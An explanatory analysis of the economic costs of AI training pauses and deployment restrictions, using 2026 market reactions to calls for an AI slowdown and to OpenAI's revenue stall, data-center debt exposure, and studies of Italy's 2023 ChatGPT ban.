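A developer that pauses training can keep making sales but has less reason to rent more computing power. A deployment restriction cuts sales immediately, while the developer still has to pay for the computers that served its customers. Nobody has measured either effect well. The companies' own pauses in 2026 were short, and Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when the government took Fable 5 offline. The closest market evidence is the sharp falls in AI shares on 14 September, after industry leaders called for a slowdown, and on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

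### Who loses money and who gains it

AI developers earn money from subscribers and business customers and spend much of it on computing power, most of which they rent from cloud companies. The cloud companies borrow to build data centers and fill them with chips, many of them made by Nvidia. When a developer spends more than it earns, investors cover the difference.

When expected growth falls, the chipmakers at the end of this chain can lose the most. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips and replaces 20,000 of them a year. If it expects demand to grow by 50% next year, it orders 70,000 chips. If a pause lowers expected growth to 10%, it orders 30,000. The chipmaker's orders are 57% lower, even though demand for AI is still growing.

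| | Training pause | Restriction on one developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Keeps current sales, loses the growth its next model would have brought | Loses the model's sales at once |
| Rival developers | Catch up if the pause does not cover them | Win some of the customers |
| Cloud companies | Save on construction, but may have idle capacity | Lose fees, unless customers switch to another model they host |
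| Chipmakers | Lose orders for expansion | Lose little if customers switch |
| Data-center lenders | Have borrowers whose growth has stalled | Are at risk if that developer is the main tenant |
| Business customers | Keep their tools and wait for better ones | Have to find a replacement quickly |

The short-run cost to a developer depends partly on how it divides its computing power between customers and research. Suppose a hypothetical developer earns $5 billion a month and pays $5 billion a month for computing power, $3 billion to serve customers and $2 billion for research. It can't cancel its computing contracts.

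| Situation (billions of dollars a month) | Revenue | Computing power | Other costs | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Training pause, research capacity idle | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Training pause, half the research capacity sold to customers | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Restriction on a model that earns half the revenue | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −3.5 |

With $21 billion in the bank, the developer could last 21 months in normal times or with its research capacity idle, but only 6 months under the restriction. A pause could even improve its finances for a while if customers want more computing power than it can now supply. Otherwise, it would have to cut prices to fill the extra capacity.

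A long pause harms an AI developer by stopping its revenue growth. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $10 billion a month next year, so it signs contracts that raise its computing bill to $8 billion a month. Its other costs are $1 billion a month. If its new models are released and sell as expected, it makes $1 billion a month. If a pause holds revenue at $5 billion a month, it loses $4 billion a month.

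### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. On Monday, Nvidia closed down 3.4% and the PHLX index of chipmakers fell 5.9%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). SoftBank fell 10.7% in Tokyo. Shares in companies that supply data centers with electricity also fell, with GE Vernova down 8% in early trading, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026).

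Shares in some of the biggest chip buyers rose. By late morning Alphabet had gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, though Amazon had lost about 1.6%, Roytburg reports. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reported Meta falling in early trading. But the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), so the late-morning gains probably lasted.

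The split fits Luria's prediction that the cloud companies would stop building if progress slowed. Their capital spending is Nvidia's revenue, so their cash flow would rise as Nvidia's sales fell. He compares this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, when it kept using the space it had already built. His account doesn't explain why Amazon was the exception among the big cloud companies that morning.

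Software companies gained even more. ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose between 4% and 7.4%, and an index of American software shares rose 3.3%. Investors had been selling these shares because they feared that AI companies would take the software companies' business, and a slowdown would give software companies longer to adapt. It would also give developers behind the frontier time to catch up, if they keep training. China's Z.AI raised another $5 billion that weekend.

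Another possible cause of SoftBank's loss was Altman's statement, also on Saturday, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which delayed the payoff SoftBank hoped for from its stake.

### Separating the essay from the other news

Investors had other reasons to sell on 14 September. That morning, oil rose above $108 a barrel after attacks in the Middle East, and the yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5%. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for companies building data centers and reduce what investors will pay for profits that are years away. finanzen.at's *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) attributes the overall market's movements that day largely to oil.

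An event study is the usual way to separate such causes. Economists first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, often from about a year of earlier trading. They then calculate an abnormal return, the part of the day's return that the market's movement does not predict:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

*R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's. *β* is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. *α*, which is close to zero, is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat.

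Nvidia closed at $210.96 on Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times. Figures in Mint's *US market crash* imply that it had closed near $218.40 on Friday, so it lost 3.4%. The S&P 500 fell 37.00 points, or 0.48%, to 7,619.98. If *β* is 2, an illustrative value, Nvidia's expected loss from the market's fall is about 1.0%. The remaining 2.4% loss, or $5.30 a share, is the abnormal return.

The S&P 500 contains Nvidia and other AI companies, so this benchmark already includes some of the essay's effect. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, fell 0.4% that day. Using it with the same *β* gives an abnormal return of −2.6%, which is hardly different from the S&P 500 result. An index of chipmakers would be a bad benchmark because the essay affected all chipmakers, and Nvidia fared better than that index.

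A fuller study would add oil prices and bond yields to the equation. Only their changes from Friday's close to Monday's close matter, and these were small. Oil had lost most of its earlier gain and was up about 1%, while the 10-year yield was down 0.014 percentage points. If Nvidia usually loses an extra 1% when oil rises 10%, and another 1% when the yield rises 0.1 percentage points, oil would account for a 0.1% loss and yields for a 0.14% gain. Traders put the probability of a Federal Reserve rate rise at about 90%, but Friday's prices probably already reflected much of that, since a high inflation figure had come out that day.

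The rise in software shares also suggests that the essay mattered, because a general fear of higher rates would normally hurt them too. But one share's return on one day is weak evidence. If Nvidia's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day, it would be −2.4% or worse on about one day in nine. The chip index is stronger evidence, because its abnormal return, calculated with the same *β*, was −4.9%, and ordinary variation of that size would rarely produce a return that low.

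Investors were reacting to a call for a pause, so even a perfect estimate of their reaction would not measure the cost of an actual pause. Luria pointed out that the developers had announced no moratorium on training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." The fall in a share price is roughly the increase in the probability of a pause multiplied by the loss if it happens. An abnormal return of −2.4% could mean that investors thought a pause had become 5 percentage points more likely and would cost Nvidia 48% of its value, or that it had become 20 points more likely and would cost 12%.

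The investor Michael Burry instead called the warnings "hype and puffery" and cover for slowing growth, according to The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development*. If other investors agreed, part of the fall in AI stocks reflected new doubts about demand for AI. But OpenAI's sales growth was accelerating that quarter, so Burry's claim of slowing growth was either wrong or premature.

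### Did the losses last?

The fall in Nvidia's share price did not last long. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reports that the stock rose slightly on Tuesday and was on its third day of gains by Thursday, the day after the Federal Reserve raised rates. It closed on 28 September near $229, about 5% above its price before the essay, based on figures in NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?*.

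The essay may still have had a lasting effect. Nvidia's board had authorized another $150 billion in share buybacks, which may have raised the price. Over a longer period, more unrelated news also affects the price. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, their standard deviation over 11 trading days is about 6.6 points, enough to hide a lasting loss of several percent.

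KC Rajkumar of Lynx Equity Strategies checked Nvidia's supply chain and found no canceled orders or slower deliveries, according to *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*. He published this within a day or so of the sell-off, too soon for Nvidia's customers to have revised plans they make many months ahead. His better point is that Amodei never asked anyone to build fewer data centers. The pacing Amodei proposes might barely affect chip sales, since AI companies can use chips not needed for research to serve their customers.

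AI shares fell again in the autumn, but this doesn't look like a delayed reaction to Amodei's essay. The chip index fell about 16% between 14 September and 4 December, cutting its gain for the year from 57% to 32%. Nvidia fell 34% over the same period. Part of its extra loss probably came from its own troubles, including Huang's resignation and return in November and investigations into whether its chips had reached China illegally. An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* blames the wider sell-off in October and November on fears that AI was earning too little.

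### 4 December, when OpenAI's revenue had stalled

Late on 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier. This was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to the version of the report published by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The next day, Nvidia fell 7.8% to $138.81. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that Oracle, which relies on OpenAI as a major customer, lost 9.5%. Three companies that rent out AI data centers, CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, each lost more than 11%.

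The news site Semafor reported on Friday that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report to regulators. Nvidia later confirmed this, citing its board's investigation of Huang and possible export-control violations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia delays quarterly filing as board probes CEO Huang, export-control practices*. The National's *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (2026) adds that the company had also found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting.

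The timing helps separate the two stories. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Shares Slide 9% To Hit Day's Low On Huang's Testimony* notes that Nvidia was already falling along with other AI shares because of the OpenAI report. In Tokyo, SoftBank was up 15% early in the day but closed down 7%, according to Associated Press figures in Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Tokyo trading ended before the American market opened.

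Other chipmakers fell too, so most of Nvidia's fall seems to have had a cause they shared. AMD had no late filing, yet it was down almost 8% by late morning, and the chip index closed 6.4% lower. Nvidia did only 1.4 percentage points worse than the index. That gap may understate the damage from the filing, because Nvidia is in the index and its troubles can hurt its suppliers.

| | 14 September | 4 December |
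|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −7.8% |
| Nvidia's abnormal return, if *β* is 2 | −2.4% | −4.9% |
| PHLX chip index | −5.9% | −6.4% |
| SoftBank | −10.7% | −7% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| Communication services (includes Alphabet and Meta) | +2.8% | −1.3% |
| US software index | +3.3% | −2.5% |

In September, investors apparently thought slower AI would help some companies at the expense of others. Software and communication companies got no such benefit from the December news, and shares in both groups fell. When demand for AI is weak, a cloud company has a reason to build less, but it will probably also earn less from what it has already built. Anthropic, which had listed its shares in November, rose 4.1%, perhaps because investors thought it was winning OpenAI's customers.

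### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

In late September, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion. The later figure of $50 billion counts sales differently, so the gap does not reflect a collapse in revenue. A separate $70 billion forecast adds to the confusion.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nearly $70 billion, reported in late September | September's sales, adjusted for comparison with Anthropic |
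| Almost $50 billion, reported on 8 October | September's sales, counted OpenAI's usual way |
| At least $70 billion | OpenAI's projection in early October for the end of 2026 |
| $50 billion, reported on 3 December | November's sales, again by OpenAI's own measure |

Anthropic's revenue figures include sales that cloud partners such as Amazon make on its behalf, while OpenAI's do not, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). To compare the two, OpenAI's investors adjusted its revenue upward to $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told investors that revenue had grown by more than 70%, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026). A 70% increase from $40 billion is $68 billion, which reporters rounded to $70 billion.

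By OpenAI's measure, revenue was therefore flat from September to November. The year-end projection, which Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg, would have required revenue to grow 40% in three months. OpenAI's measure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a brief surge can raise it quickly, and none of these figures is money the company received over a year.

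The stall is also evidence about the effects of pauses, because OpenAI went without a new flagship model for part of this period. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, and did not release GPT-6.2 until 17 November. The Journal attributes the stall largely to GPT-6.2's weak debut, but that model was on sale for only two of the nine weeks, so the lack of an October release may have mattered as much.

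If so, revenue from existing models held steady but did not grow, which is what supporters and opponents of a pause would both expect. OpenAI's internal outlook was apparently about $62 billion, so the shortfall was about $1 billion a month. The missing release is unlikely to explain all of it. Rivals launched models during those weeks, which they could not do in a joint pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic cut some prices. OpenAI also mistakenly undercharged most GPT-6.2 users against their usage limits at launch (Gupta, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*), so fewer of them needed to buy extra credits.

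### Fixed commitments and debt

OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, around 15 times its annualized revenue. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year. The company says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover about eight months at that rate. Payments probably start lower and rise later, and some contracts may let OpenAI delay or withdraw. But it needs rapid growth, and a year with no growth would force it to renegotiate contracts or raise a lot of money.

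Investors were already becoming more cautious in December. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, down from at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. A long pause would increase OpenAI's need for outside money and give investors less reason to provide it.

When a data center is financed with debt, a fall in rent reduces its owners' income by a much larger percentage. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion at 10% to build one and expects $2 billion a year in rent. After $500 million in running costs and $800 million in interest, it has $700 million left. If a pause lowers rents by 25%, running costs and interest stay the same, so the owners' income falls by 71% to $200 million. If rents fall by more than 35%, the company can't cover its interest.

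NDTV Profit uses this difference to explain why CoreWeave fell further than the chip designers on 4 December. CoreWeave had already lost more than a quarter of its value in one week in October because of worries about its debt, according to NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq Jumps 1.6% As Chip Stocks Set To End Nine-Day Losing Streak*. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, told Reuters on 14 September that if the race slows, "the leases, debt and power commitments remain", which could turn a fall in share prices into a problem for lenders.

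Some suppliers also finance their customers, which concentrates the risk. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing* reports that Nvidia has agreed to guarantee part of the value of an OpenAI data center in Ohio. If OpenAI stopped growing, Nvidia could both lose chip sales and have to pay on the guarantee.

The design of a pause affects who bears these losses. A lender can plan for a three-month pause with a fixed end date by letting a borrower pay late. An open-ended pause is harder to plan for, because nobody knows whether the borrower will ever need the new building. Who bears the losses may also depend on whether a government orders the pause. Some contracts excuse customers from paying when the law prevents them from using what they bought, but few would excuse a developer that stopped voluntarily. If an order does excuse the developer,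 the cloud company and its lenders bear the loss instead.

The damage could spread beyond AI companies, because much of the stock market's expected growth depends on AI. Bank of America expects technology companies to provide half of the growth in S&P 500 earnings over the next year, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. A long pause could therefore hurt people who own AI shares only through their pension funds.

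But some of these losses may come anyway. The research firm Capital Economics already expects an AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 to fall more than 20% by the end of that year. If companies are building data centers that will never pay for themselves, stopping sooner saves money, even if Nvidia's shareholders lose. Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that Max Kettner of HSBC thinks slower construction could eventually make AI companies more profitable. A fall in chipmakers' shares is therefore a poor measure of what a pause costs society, because some of the money chipmakers lose stays with the companies that would have bought the chips.

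Anthropic's share price is slight evidence that investors can tolerate a short pause. On 3 December, about a week after Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run until January, its shares were 45% above the price it sold them at in November. But the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic had released new models just before it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the best-studied case of how a deployment restriction affects business customers. On 31 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority announced that it was blocking the service over privacy concerns. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy information and age checks.

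In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky analyzed hourly data on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in output in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected every country equally. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

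Workarounds probably helped limit the disruption. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy's Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with those of a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar pattern before the ban. Italians' use of tools for evading the block rose significantly. If nobody made up the lost work later, two days at half speed amounted to losing one working day out of about 18 during the ban, or 5% to 6% of the month's output.

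The 50% estimate is surprisingly large. ChatGPT was four months old, and even if half of these programmers used it, all of those users would have had to stop work completely to produce a fall of that size. Some may have spent those days looking for a way around the block. GitHub activity is also a rough measure of useful work, since a programmer can have a productive day without publishing anything.

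The two economists reached a different result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which tracked the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users. During the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code than before. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. One possible explanation is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, while experts knew which work to give it. The second paper is more persuasive because its sample is larger, and its results do not support the claim that output generally collapsed.

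*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors, compared listed Italian companies that were more exposed to generative AI with less exposed ones. The more exposed companies' shares returned about 9% less during the ban.

Losing ChatGPT for a month could not plausibly explain the 9% fall. If a company is worth 20 years of its current profits, losing an entire month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.4%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or more hostile regulation. Or the exposed companies may have done badly for other reasons, which is hard to rule out with only a few weeks of trading in one small market. Exposure also measures how much a company could use AI, which in early 2023 was often very different from how much it did.

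Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is weak evidence of what a worldwide restriction would do. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through foreign servers or use other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant. A worldwide restriction on every comparable model would remove most of these options, and companies now depend on AI much more than they did in 2023. Customers could therefore lose far more than studies of the Italian ban suggest. The ban also had little effect on suppliers, because Italy's chatbot users made up too little of demand to change anyone's plans for chips or data centers.

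The Italian evidence is an even weaker guide to the effects of a global training pause, because a pause would have let Italians keep using the version of ChatGPT they already had. The main costs of a pause would fall on the developers, chipmakers and lenders that had planned for the next version.
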